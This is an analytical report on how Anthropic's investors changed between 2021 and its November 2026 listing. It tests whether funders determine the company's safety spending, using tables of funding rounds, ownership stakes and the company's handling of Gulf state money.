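# Anthropic's changing investors and its safety work, 2021–2026: do funders decide how much goes to safety?

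## The hypothesis that funders set safety spending, and what Anthropic's history can test

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of models. Seven former employees of its rival OpenAI, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, attributes the split mainly to the founders' view that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some former employees also cite a personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who work to prevent harm from advanced AI. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Its members came to see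 AI as a grave and neglected danger. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. By November 2026, when it went public on Nasdaq, it had more than 5,000 employees.

Anthropic's investors changed over the same years. The first included people close to effective altruism. Later money came from Amazon and Google, venture firms and asset managers, Gulf state funds, chip suppliers and finally the stock market. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), critics expect the listing to test whether the company still puts safety ahead of commercial success. Some former allies think it has already failed that test, while a company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remains true to its original vision. Much of this dispute rests on a causal claim that the critics seldom state, which is that a developer's spending on safety depends on what its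 funders want. This report calls that claim funder-driven allocation.

### Investors and outcomes

Effective-altruist investors are early backers tied to the effective altruism movement or to its concern about AI catastrophe. The title of the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* lists three of them: a co-founder of Facebook, an early engineer of Skype, and the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They bought shares rather than making donations, so they stood to profit like any shareholder. A strategic investor is a company that invests partly for business reasons, such as selling the developer cloud computing or chips. Amazon and Google are the clearest examples. A sovereign investor is a fund that a state owns or controls, such as the Qatar Investment Authority.

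The remaining funders are financial investors, which include venture capital firms, asset managers and, since November 2026, anyone who buys the stock. They want the shares to gain value, which doesn't necessarily make them cautious. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter on how companies lose their social aims, says that venture firms spread money across many startups in the hope of one or two enormous successes, which gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies.

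Investors of the same kind can want different things from a company. In March 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department over restrictions on military use of Claude. For *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) spoke with six of the company's investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought it was right even if it hurt the company. Both are financial investors. Any prediction from funder-driven allocation therefore needs an assumption about what each kind of investor wants, and the usual one, that altruists want safety and everyone else wants profit, is too crude to be very reliable.

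Two outcomes can be followed over the whole period. The first is the safety staffing share, which is the number of staff who work mainly on safety divided by a stated total, either all staff or research staff only. Where figures have been published, the computing power given to safety work should be considered alongside it. The second is how often, how prominently and to whom Anthropic's leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk, meaning harm from AI on a vast scale or AI that escapes human control.

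Neither outcome measures the authority of safety researchers, since a company could employ many and ignore them, or employ a few and give them a veto. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, a commentary for investors, Sharma (2026) asks who can insist on delaying a release when the delay means missing a revenue target, and advises boards to calculate the cost of a 90-day pause before they approve a launch.

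### How investors could change a safety budget

The hypothesis that funders set safety spending is a causal claim. It implies that Anthropic's safety spending would have been different if the company had raised the same sums in the same months from investors with different wishes. The sums have to be the same because money can affect safety's share of staff regardless of who provides it. Money from any source lets a company hire salespeople, and if a larger sales force shrinks the safety share, that is an effect of having money, unless other funders supplying as much would have got a different result.

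The hypothesis can also be stated more or less strongly. In a strong form, the wishes of the current main investors determine the safety share, and a change of investors changes that share within a year or so. In a weak form, those wishes have some effect at some point. Few people would deny the weak form, and almost no staffing figure could refute it.

The most obvious way for funders to set safety spending is through votes or board seats, but on paper Anthropic's investors have little such control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for public sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The strategic partners mainly hold Class N stock, which has full economic rights but generally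 no vote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the trustees' position by saying that they should be independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'.

The trust only partly insulates Anthropic from its stockholders. Writing before the listing, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe what they call a kill switch, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which puts this power closer to insiders than to outside investors. If investors could influence safety spending only through direct control, those without votes should have no effect on it, however much they had invested.

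But investors can attach conditions to their money even if they have no vote. They can make the next instalment depend on a target, or require the developer to buy their services in return for the investment. A supplier can have even more influence, because a developer that runs on one company's servers depends on that company every day. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites Altman's remark that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft, its investor and supplier, cut it off.

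A third possibility is that funders influence the company without asking for anything, because leaders who will need more capital next year can shape it now to suit whoever might supply it. A comment on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a post from a 2024 training programme for AI safety researchers, similarly argues that future investors will study how OpenAI treated its past ones before deciding what a stake is worth. Anthropic has such a motive. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and expects it to need still more computing.

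The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a related mechanism, amoral drift, in listed companies. A bidder offers shareholders a high price for a company, planning to raise its profits by dropping its scruples. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, feels no responsibility, and sells. Directors can foresee this, so they drop the scruples themselves before any bidder appears. A hostile bid for Anthropic would have to get past the founders' 50.1%, so the mechanism fits Anthropic badly. But a company can still change its budget in anticipation of money that hasn't arrived, without any trace of a request.

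Selection works in the opposite direction, because investors choose a company that already suits them. The two then agree, although neither has changed the other. One investor told Mathews about a dinner in 2023, during the fundraising for a $750 million round, at which Dario Amodei grew so agitated about the dangers of AI that his body twisted. This made an impression on the investor, who believed that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. The investor wanted safety for commercial reasons and chose a company that already offered it.

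Selection can explain much of the link between investors and company outcomes in venture capital. Companies with more experienced venture investors go public more often, which may be because those investors help them or because they pick better companies. In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) used a model of how investors and companies pair up to estimate the two effects separately, and found sorting almost twice as important as influence. Going public is very different from safety spending, so the ratio does not carry over, but anyone who infers investors' influence directly from which companies they back will probably overstate it.

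Selection can also work across the whole industry. If nobody will fund a certain kind of developer, it never gets started, so funders shape the industry without changing any one company's budget. According to the 2024 post, this pressure is real but works only on average and over long periods; in the short run, investors often fail to stop companies from ruining themselves. In the discussion of the early investors, participants disagree about whether it applied to Anthropic's start. One supposes that the company would have had a harder time starting up without Moskovitz and a fellow investor in its Series A, an early funding round, but a reply flatly denies this.

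### What else could move the budget, or hold it still

The founders may decide safety spending themselves, because they believe in safety and have the power to act on it. If so, a change of investors would not affect the budget, but it would change when founders left or changed their minds. All seven are members of the company that holds the founders' votes, so this cause has been present throughout. This explanation easily accounts for a steady budget, and it can also account for a changing one if the founders' beliefs shifted. But if we infer their beliefs only from their conduct, it fits any budget. Testing it requires an independent record of what the founders thought at the time.

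Habits fixed at founding can outlast the people who formed them. NPR reported that on the day of the listing, Amodei told the audience that an obsession with safety was "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start". If he is right, the safety share should hold up for years and then fade slowly as newcomers outnumber the early staff, with no jump when a funding round closes. The founding language should also outlast the practice, since repeating a phrase is easier than keeping up a budget.

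Customers might be paying for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer selling access to its AI to firms that bear costs when it misbehaves. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the developer invests in safety to charge higher fees, and competition among the firms generally increases that investment. The paper assumes that these firms are alike, though real customers differ. If its account is right, safety spending should rise and fall with sales to businesses, whoever owns the shares, and should focus more on failures that customers notice. Each customer would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe, so the developer's leaders might well talk more about reliability and less about extinction.

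Competition with other developers could raise or lower safety spending. A company afraid of falling behind may move people and computing from safety to new products. Anthropic says it hopes for the reverse, a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety. Either way, if competition drives spending, changes should follow rivals' releases rather than funding rounds, and developers with quite different investors should change together.

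Employees may also influence how much goes to safety. Some joined because of safety and can threaten to leave if the company neglects it. Many also own shares, or rights to them, and gain when the company's value rises. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders" and considers them a greater danger to an AI company's mission than ordinary shareholders, because the company cannot work without them. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, some 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, by Fried and Reiter's figures, and the board gave way. If employees decide, safety spending should depend on who they are and what their shares are worth. This explanation is hard to separate from the hypothesis that funders decide, because investors set the share price. A new investor who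 makes no demands but pays twice the old price still changes how much employees with equity stand to lose.

### One company, before and after

The available test compares the two outcomes at Anthropic while one kind of investor dominates with the same outcomes after another kind has arrived. Staying within one company keeps the founders and the declared mission the same, which a comparison between companies cannot do. But there is no second Anthropic that kept its first investors, so any difference reflects the combined effect of everything that changed in between, including new investors, many more staff, products to sell and stronger rivals. The comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference the new investors caused.

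A steady safety staffing share would count heavily against the strong form of funder-driven allocation, which says the share follows the current investors. It would still be consistent with selection, in which investors back the company because they like it as it is. Those investors would have no reason to ask for a change, even if they had the power to force one. The effect of new investors could also be delayed. By early December 2026 public shareholders had owned the stock for about two weeks, too short a time for their wishes to affect staffing figures. If leaders instead anticipated those wishes and adjusted the budget a year before the listing, the change would fall in the "before" period and the comparison would miss it.

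If the share fell instead, that would not prove the hypothesis. A hypothetical company might grow from 100 staff, with 30 on safety, to 5,000, with 750 on safety. Its safety share would halve even though its safety staff grew twenty-five times over. This could happen without anyone asking for less safety, because the company hired mostly people to sell a product and keep it running. Investors did pay for that growth and want it, as a defender of the hypothesis could point out, but one company's staffing figures cannot show whether altruists with the same billions would have built a smaller sales force.

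The ratings in the table are judgements of how strongly each observation would support or count against each account. "Strongly for" means that the observation would be much more likely if the account were true than if it were false, and "neutral" means that it would be about as likely either way.

| Observation | Funder-driven allocation, strong form | Selection by investors | Founders' convictions | Founding habits | Customer demand | Competition | Employees' wishes |
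|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share holds steady as investors change | Strongly against | Weakly for | Weakly for | Weakly for | Weakly against | Weakly against | Weakly against |
| Safety share falls gradually as staff grows | Weakly for | Neutral | Weakly against | Neutral | Weakly against | Weakly for | Neutral |
| Safety share jumps when a new kind of investor arrives, with growth and products steady | Strongly for | Weakly against | Weakly against | Strongly against | Weakly against | Neutral | Neutral |
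| Developers with different investors change in the same way at the same time | Strongly against | Neutral | Weakly against | Weakly against | Weakly for | Strongly for | Neutral |
| Leaders speak less of catastrophe while the safety share holds | Weakly against | Neutral | Weakly against | Weakly against | Weakly for | Neutral | Neutral |
| A document shows that an investor's demand altered safety spending | Strongly for | Weakly against | Weakly against | Weakly against | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

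Staffing counts will most likely show that the share of staff working on safety held steady or fell gradually. Both trends are rated mostly as weak evidence, although a steady share would be considerable evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. Stronger evidence for any of the accounts has to come from the timing of a change, from other developers, or from a record of a request and the company's response.

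## Who invested in Anthropic from 2021 to the 2026 stock market listing

A test based on timing requires knowing when Anthropic's investors changed and by how much. Startups raise money in rounds, selling a batch of new shares at one price in each. The first large round is called Series A, the next Series B, and so on. The share price implies a value for the whole company, and a post-money valuation includes the cash just raised. Amazon and Google also invested outside the lettered rounds, often through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares.

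Anthropic announced most of the funding rounds itself. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) collects the company's announcements from March 2025 to May 2026 and checks Amazon's payments against Amazon's quarterly filings. Anthropic (2026) gives the proceeds of the November listing. The company published much less about prices and instalments in 2023 and 2024, so the rows for those years rely partly on press reports from the time and on the data service Kando.

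| Date | Round or deal | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead or buyer | Type of investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | $124 million | Not stated | Jaan Tallinn | Mainly effective-altruist |
| April 2022 | Series B | $580 million | Not stated | Sam Bankman-Fried | Mainly effective-altruist |
| Early 2023 | Share purchase | About $300 million | Not stated | Google | Strategic |
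| May 2023 | Series C | $450 million | $5 billion | Spark Capital | Mainly financial |
| August 2023 | Share purchase | $100 million | Not stated | SK Telecom | Strategic |
| September 2023 | Convertible notes | $1.25 billion paid, $2.75 billion promised | Not stated | Amazon | Strategic |
| October 2023 | Investment agreement | $500 million paid, $1.5 billion promised | Not stated | Google | Strategic |
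| Early 2024 | Series D | $750 million | About $18 billion | Menlo Ventures | Financial |
| November 2024 | Convertible notes | $4 billion, in instalments | Not stated | Amazon | Strategic |
| Early 2025 | Further investment | About $1 billion | Not stated | Google | Strategic |
| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | Mainly financial |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ | Financial and sovereign |
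| November 2025 | Investment agreement | Up to $15 billion promised | Not stated | Microsoft and Nvidia | Strategic |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue | Financial, sovereign and some strategic |
| April 2026 | Investment agreement | $5 billion paid, up to $20 billion promised | Not stated | Amazon | Strategic |
| April 2026 | Investment agreement | $10 billion paid, up to $30 billion promised | Not stated | Google | Strategic |
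| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion, of which $15 billion was promised earlier | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | Mainly financial |
| November 2026 | Public offering | $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | Public buyers at $83 a share | Stock market |
| November 2026 | Private sale | $26 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Seven technology companies | Strategic |

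### The first $704 million

Dario Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn, who had for years funded projects meant to make AI safer, led the Series A round. Anthropic's announcement named four other participants. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research easily fit the altruist label. The center is a nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of new technology, and the EA Forum wiki lists it under its later name, Polaris Ventures. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came from outside the movement, and James McClave is harder to classify. Anthropic never said how much each investor paid.

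In the same announcement, Amodei said the investors "support us in this mission" and that he expected the company to concentrate on research for the time being. His praise is weak evidence of what the investors wanted, because chief executives announcing a round nearly always praise its funders. His comment about research is more useful, because it shows that Anthropic could raise $124 million without promising a product soon.

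Most of the Series B money came from the FTX group, which paid about $500 million, according to records from FTX's later bankruptcy. That was 86% of the round and 71% of everything Anthropic had raised since its founding. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time. Besides Bankman-Fried, SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) lists Caroline Ellison (who ran FTX's sister trading firm), Nishad Singh (FTX's head of engineering), McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

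FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Anthropic had already received FTX's money, so the bankruptcy didn't reduce its cash, but its largest altruist funder could not invest in the next round. This event is unusually informative about whether funders matter, because investors normally leave a company for reasons connected with the company, whereas FTX's collapse had nothing to do with how much Anthropic spent on safety.

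### Google, Spark Capital and Amazon in 2023

Google invested about $300 million a few months later. In May 2023 the venture firm Spark Capital led Series C, which also brought a Spark partner onto Anthropic's board. Kando values the company at $4.55 billion before that round, and therefore $5 billion after it. Google took part again, as did Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of a large software company, so even this mainly financial round included some strategic investment.

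Amazon then paid $1.25 billion in September and promised $2.75 billion more. The first payment was nearly twice the total Anthropic had received in the two altruist-led rounds. In October, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion and paid $500 million of it immediately.

The list of rounds fits two explanations equally well. Anthropic may have turned to technology companies because the altruists' largest fortune had vanished. Or it may have outgrown the altruists anyway, because training larger models was becoming too expensive for most philanthropists to fund. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic's need for computing changed who invested in it, rather than new investors changing the company.

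### How Abu Dhabi bought part of FTX's stake

FTX's shares passed to its bankruptcy estate, which had to sell FTX's assets to repay customers and other creditors. By early 2024 the shares made up just under 8% of Anthropic. The estate's filings with the Delaware bankruptcy court describe two sales, both at about $30 a share. In March 2024 about two dozen buyers agreed to pay $884 million for roughly two-thirds of the stake. The largest buyer, a company owned by the Abu Dhabi sovereign investor Mubadala, bought about $500 million worth. The trading firm Jane Street, several Fidelity funds and the Ford Foundation bought smaller amounts. A few months later the estate sold the remaining third for about $452 million, and the venture firm G Squared bought the largest part.

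Mubadala's purchase works out at nearly 3% of Anthropic. So a Gulf state fund owned part of the company well before 2025, even though Anthropic had refused to allow Saudi money into the same sale. The $1.3 billion went to FTX's creditors, not Anthropic, and was well above the $500 million FTX had invested.

The resale therefore changed who owned Anthropic but not how much it could spend. If owners who bring no new cash can still influence the safety budget, that budget should change during or soon after the first half of 2024. The change would probably be small, because the block was only 8% of the company and a bankruptcy estate had already held it for over a year.

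### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

Financial investors had been a minority until then. Menlo Ventures put in $750 million in early 2024, and Bessemer Venture Partners wrote an internal memo about investing in Anthropic that April. A CNBC account cited in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the memo's writers saw a risk of a partial or even total loss on the investment if the company fell short of its goals. Lightspeed led the $3.5 billion Series E in March 2025.

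Anthropic raised $13 billion in its Series F in September 2025, more than the $11.09 billion that Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) says it had raised in total by late 2024. ICONIQ led the round with Fidelity and Lightspeed, and Anthropic listed the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors. Judging by the announcements, this was the first time a Gulf state fund had put money directly into Anthropic.

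Two months later Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. "A portion" of the Microsoft and Nvidia investment arrived in Series G in February 2026. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* identifies GIC, one of that round's leaders, as Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, was one of several co-leads. Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) lists state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among the backers. The amount each of them paid has not been made public, so the sovereign share cannot be calculated.

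Amazon and Google made new commitments in April 2026. Amazon paid $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, to become available as it delivered computing capacity. Google paid $10 billion and offered up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Series H followed in May and raised $65 billion, including $15 billion that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud businesses, had promised earlier. In the press release, which GIC (2026) posted on its website, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter, one of the lead investors, speaks of Anthropic's chance to "capture the enormous opportunity ahead". The 2021 announcement was about a mission. The later release shows what the new investors were happy to say in public, though press releases are a poor guide to private motives.

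Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing, directly or through partners. He also shows that $12.5 billion of the $26 billion wasn't new, because Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward sums they had already promised conditionally.

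### Each investor type's share of the money

The next table shows the cumulative cash Anthropic had received by each date. Series A and B count entirely as altruist money. The other lettered rounds count as financial and sovereign money combined, except for the $15 billion from hyperscalers in Series H. Deals with a single technology company count as strategic. The table excludes the resale of FTX's stake and the roughly $2 billion that existing shareholders received for stock they sold in the public offering.

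| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | After the listing, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective-altruist investors | 100% | 21% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Strategic investors | 0% | 65% | 38% | 26% |
| Financial and sovereign investors | 0% | 14% | 60% | 38% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| **Total paid in** | **$0.7 billion** | **$3.3 billion** | **$29.5 billion** | **$257 billion** |
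| Promised but unpaid | None known | $4.25 billion | Up to $15 billion | At least $27.5 billion |

Several of these figures are uncertain. The altruist share for 2022 is at most 100%, because Schmidt and perhaps others in the first two rounds were not altruists, and at least 71%, which counts only FTX's money. On the same basis, the share at the end of 2023 is between 15% and 21%. By 2025, it no longer matters which early investors are counted as altruists.

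Google's payments are the hardest to trace. *Anthropic follow the money*, an anonymous web page that draws on court filings, puts them above $3 billion before the 2026 agreement, and the table uses $3 billion for the end of 2025. Google then paid $10 billion in April 2026. Zinner reports that $20 billion of its promise remained just before the listing, down from $30 billion, which suggests Google had paid another $10 billion in the meantime. That would account for the non-Amazon part of the hyperscalers' $15 billion in Series H, though Anthropic has named only Amazon's share.

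On these assumptions, Anthropic received $139.5 billion before the listing, close to the $141 billion that Mowshowitz gives, working from the S-1. If Google's April payment had instead been an early part of Series H, the total would fall about $10 billion short of Mowshowitz's figure. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a platform for trading private shares, shows a lower total of $118.15 billion in June 2026, probably because it leaves out some of the notes that Amazon and Google bought.

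It remains unclear how much of the $15 billion promised by Microsoft and Nvidia went into Series G. If all of it did, strategic investors supplied 32% of the total by November 2026 rather than 26%, and financial and sovereign investors supplied 32% rather than 38%. The unpaid promises in the last column are $15 billion from Amazon as of its mid-2026 filing, $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD.

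Of Mowshowitz's $141 billion, $131 billion was still on hand. Since its founding, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money on net, roughly what it had raised by the end of 2024, because customers paid for most of its other spending. Most of the 2026 investors' money was unspent when the company filed to go public, so it can hardly have paid for many safety researchers or salespeople. But having that money let Anthropic sign enormous contracts for computing, so it may have changed the company's plans before it was spent.

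### When the composition changed most

Anthropic's mix of investors changed most sharply in 2023. Altruist money made up all or most of the total at the start of the year, at most 48% after Series C in May, and at most 25% after Amazon paid its first instalment in September. Evidence about what Anthropic did when it was funded mostly by altruists must therefore date from before about May 2023, which rules out a safety headcount from 2024, taken after Amazon and Google had invested.

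Strategic investors predominated for about two years. Subtracting the altruist money and the two venture rounds from Notice's total for late 2024 leaves about 83% for them. The next change came with Series F in September 2025. If all of Amazon's and Google's payments for 2025 count as already made, that round raised the financial and sovereign share from about 28% to 60%. It also brought in Qatar, so the arrival of both Gulf money and the asset managers can be dated to that month.

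The listing is the third break. In a single transaction, buyers in the public offering supplied 36% of all the money Anthropic had ever raised. The company announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an offering, and it must have been preparing for some time before that. A search for changes made in anticipation of the listing should therefore start by mid-2026 at the latest.

The total raised grew at all three breaks, nearly fivefold in 2023, by about four-fifths with Series F, and by about five-sixths with the listing. This makes it hard to test whether funders decide how much goes to safety, because Anthropic never changed its kind of investor while raising the same amount as before. The resale of FTX's stake is the only change of ownership recorded here that brought the company no money.

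### Who owns the company, and what the first backers kept

Investors' stakes are not proportional to the money they put in, because early investors paid less per share. Zinner takes the figures for Amazon and Google from the final prospectus. They include the shares issued in the listing and the private sale but not the underwriters' extra shares, which reduced both stakes slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported slightly higher projections from the preliminary prospectus. The other percentages in the table are estimates, calculated by dividing each holding by about 18 billion shares, based on a $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 per share.

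| Holder | Paid to Anthropic | Share of all money paid in | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion | 7% | 14.6% |
| Google | About $33 billion | 13% | 13.4% |
| Seven co-founders together | Not known | Not known | About 9% |
| Buyers in the public offering | $91.6 billion | 36% | About 6% |
| Menlo Ventures | At least $750 million | At least 0.3% | About 1.7% |
| Lightspeed | Not known | Not known | About 1.7% |

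The founders' figure comes from *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which reports from the filing that each founder holds about 240 million shares. The figures for Menlo and Lightspeed come from Dina, who reports stakes worth about $25 billion each at the listing price and about $10 billion for Bessemer.

Public buyers paid five times as much as Amazon and own less than half as much of the company. Google's later investments also bought less of the company per dollar than its early ones. Nolan reports that, according to court documents, Google held roughly 14%, with a contractual ceiling of 15%, when it had invested only a few billion dollars. It then invested about $30 billion more and now holds 13.4%. The additional money did little more than keep its stake from shrinking as Anthropic issued new shares to other investors.

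Amazon's and Google's stakes are both in Class N stock, so the two companies would rank as the most influential outside investors in Anthropic if influence were measured by shares owned, but would have almost no influence if it were measured by votes.

Of the altruist investors, FTX kept no shares. Forbes.kz reported in the week after the listing that Tallinn's investment had made him a billionaire. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling the shares. The stake would be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz, who had also sat in on board meetings without a vote, told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic should slow down. KSL still listed Schmidt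 among the company's main investors in October 2026.

New shares reduced each existing investor's percentage of the company. Each round cut that percentage by a fraction equal to the new money divided by the post-money valuation, which was 9% for Series C, 4% for Series D, 6% for Series E, 7% for Series F, 8% for Series G, 7% for Series H and 8% for the listing. Together, these cuts would leave a backer from 2021 or 2022 who never bought more shares or sold any with at most about 60% of the original percentage. The true figure must be lower, because the calculation leaves out the stock that Anthropic gave its employees and most of the shares that Amazon and Google received for their notes.

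Dilution on that scale is ordinary for a company that has raised so much, and it left the remaining altruists very rich. But they stopped being an important source of new money. Anthropic could not have paid for its research in 2022 without them. By November 2026, everything they had ever invested came to less than 1% of what the company raised that month.

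## The refusal of Saudi money in 2024 and the decision to seek Gulf money in 2025

Funding records show who invested in Anthropic and when, but rarely what its leaders thought they were accepting along with the money. Gulf money is a partial exception. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in March 2024, and in July 2025 Dario Amodei wrote to staff to explain why the company would now seek investment from the Gulf states.

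### The exclusion of Saudi buyers

Anthropic would not have received the Saudi money it refused in 2024, because the shares for sale belonged to FTX. Anthropic's founders took no part in the fundraising but had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. CNBC reported that the company had ruled out Saudi investors. According to The Block, one of CNBC's anonymous sources said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* adds that other state funds had shown interest. All these accounts rely on CNBC's reporting, so the national security explanation comes from one unnamed person.

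"National security" could mean that the executives feared a foreign government would learn about Anthropic's technology, gain influence over the company, or simply profit from something strategically important. Only the fear of influence is close to a concern about funders deciding how money is spent, and even that may not have been about safety research. Still, someone at Anthropic thought it worth preventing Saudi investors from buying even a small, second-hand stake.

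Refusing Saudi money also cost Anthropic little, because if excluding the Saudis lowered the price, FTX's creditors bore the loss. The founders did not use their veto against Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund that bought about $500 million of FTX's shares. The United Arab Emirates is not a democracy either, so Anthropic can't have been applying a general rule against letting authoritarian governments own its stock.

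Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company at first ruled out money from the whole region, on moral as well as security grounds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern state wealth as a source that Anthropic had previously ignored. Both may be right about money that Anthropic raised for itself, but neither fits the resale, in which an Emirati fund was the largest buyer.

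### Amodei's message to staff

In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his main reasons. Amodei wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. That was at least six times what all investors together had paid Anthropic by then. Without access to this money, he wrote, it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

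Amodei acknowledged that taking Gulf money would "enrich dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Amodei wrote this for colleagues, which makes it better evidence of the reasoning than a press release would be. But he was still trying to persuade a staff that included many people who had joined Anthropic because of its mission, and he would have known that a message to all of them might leak.

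The argument is easier to examine as a list of premises. Two of them are steps that a company with Anthropic's mission needs if the money is to serve that mission:

1. Gulf investors have $100 billion or more available (Amodei's claim).
2. Without access to that money, Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the developers of the most capable models (Amodei's claim).
3. Anthropic can do more for safety at the frontier than behind it (needed to connect the money to the mission).
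4. Gulf investors would not gain enough influence over Anthropic to undo that good (needed for the same reason).
5. Making authoritarian rulers richer is a real harm, but a smaller one than the benefit (Amodei's judgement).

### The funds that invested

The Qatar Investment Authority came first, in September 2025, when Anthropic named it as one of 19 "significant investors" in Series F, alongside the three firms that led the round. *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that the size of its stake was undisclosed. In the Series G announcement in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed Qatar's fund again and named MGX of Abu Dhabi as one of five co-leads.

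Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. Semafor reports that MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX helped lead one of Anthropic's funding rounds two years after Anthropic's executives reportedly kept out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

Anthropic (2026) named MGX, but not Qatar's fund, as an investor in its Series H round in May 2026, although Zawya reports that the Qatari fund also took part. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic named only its significant investors. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* cites a Bloomberg report that MGX then bought more shares in the public offering.

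| Date | Transaction | Emirati buyer | Qatari buyer | Amount made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resale of FTX's stake | Mubadala | None known | About $500 million |
| September 2025 | Series F | None named | Qatar Investment Authority | No |
| February 2026 | Series G | MGX, as a co-lead | Qatar Investment Authority | No |
| May 2026 | Series H | MGX | Qatar Investment Authority, according to Zawya | No |
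| November 2026 | Public offering | MGX | None known | No |

It is unclear when MGX first bought shares. Varghese writes that it already had a stake before Series G, while EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* calls Qatar's fund the only known Middle Eastern backer before that round. Whichever account is right, EnterpriseAM overlooked Mubadala's purchase.

In its announcements, Anthropic did not say how much either fund invested or mention any special rights. However, an MGX spokesperson said the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The holding must have been worth more than the gain, so MGX had at least 206 million shares, or just over 1% of the company. It may own considerably more, depending on what it paid.

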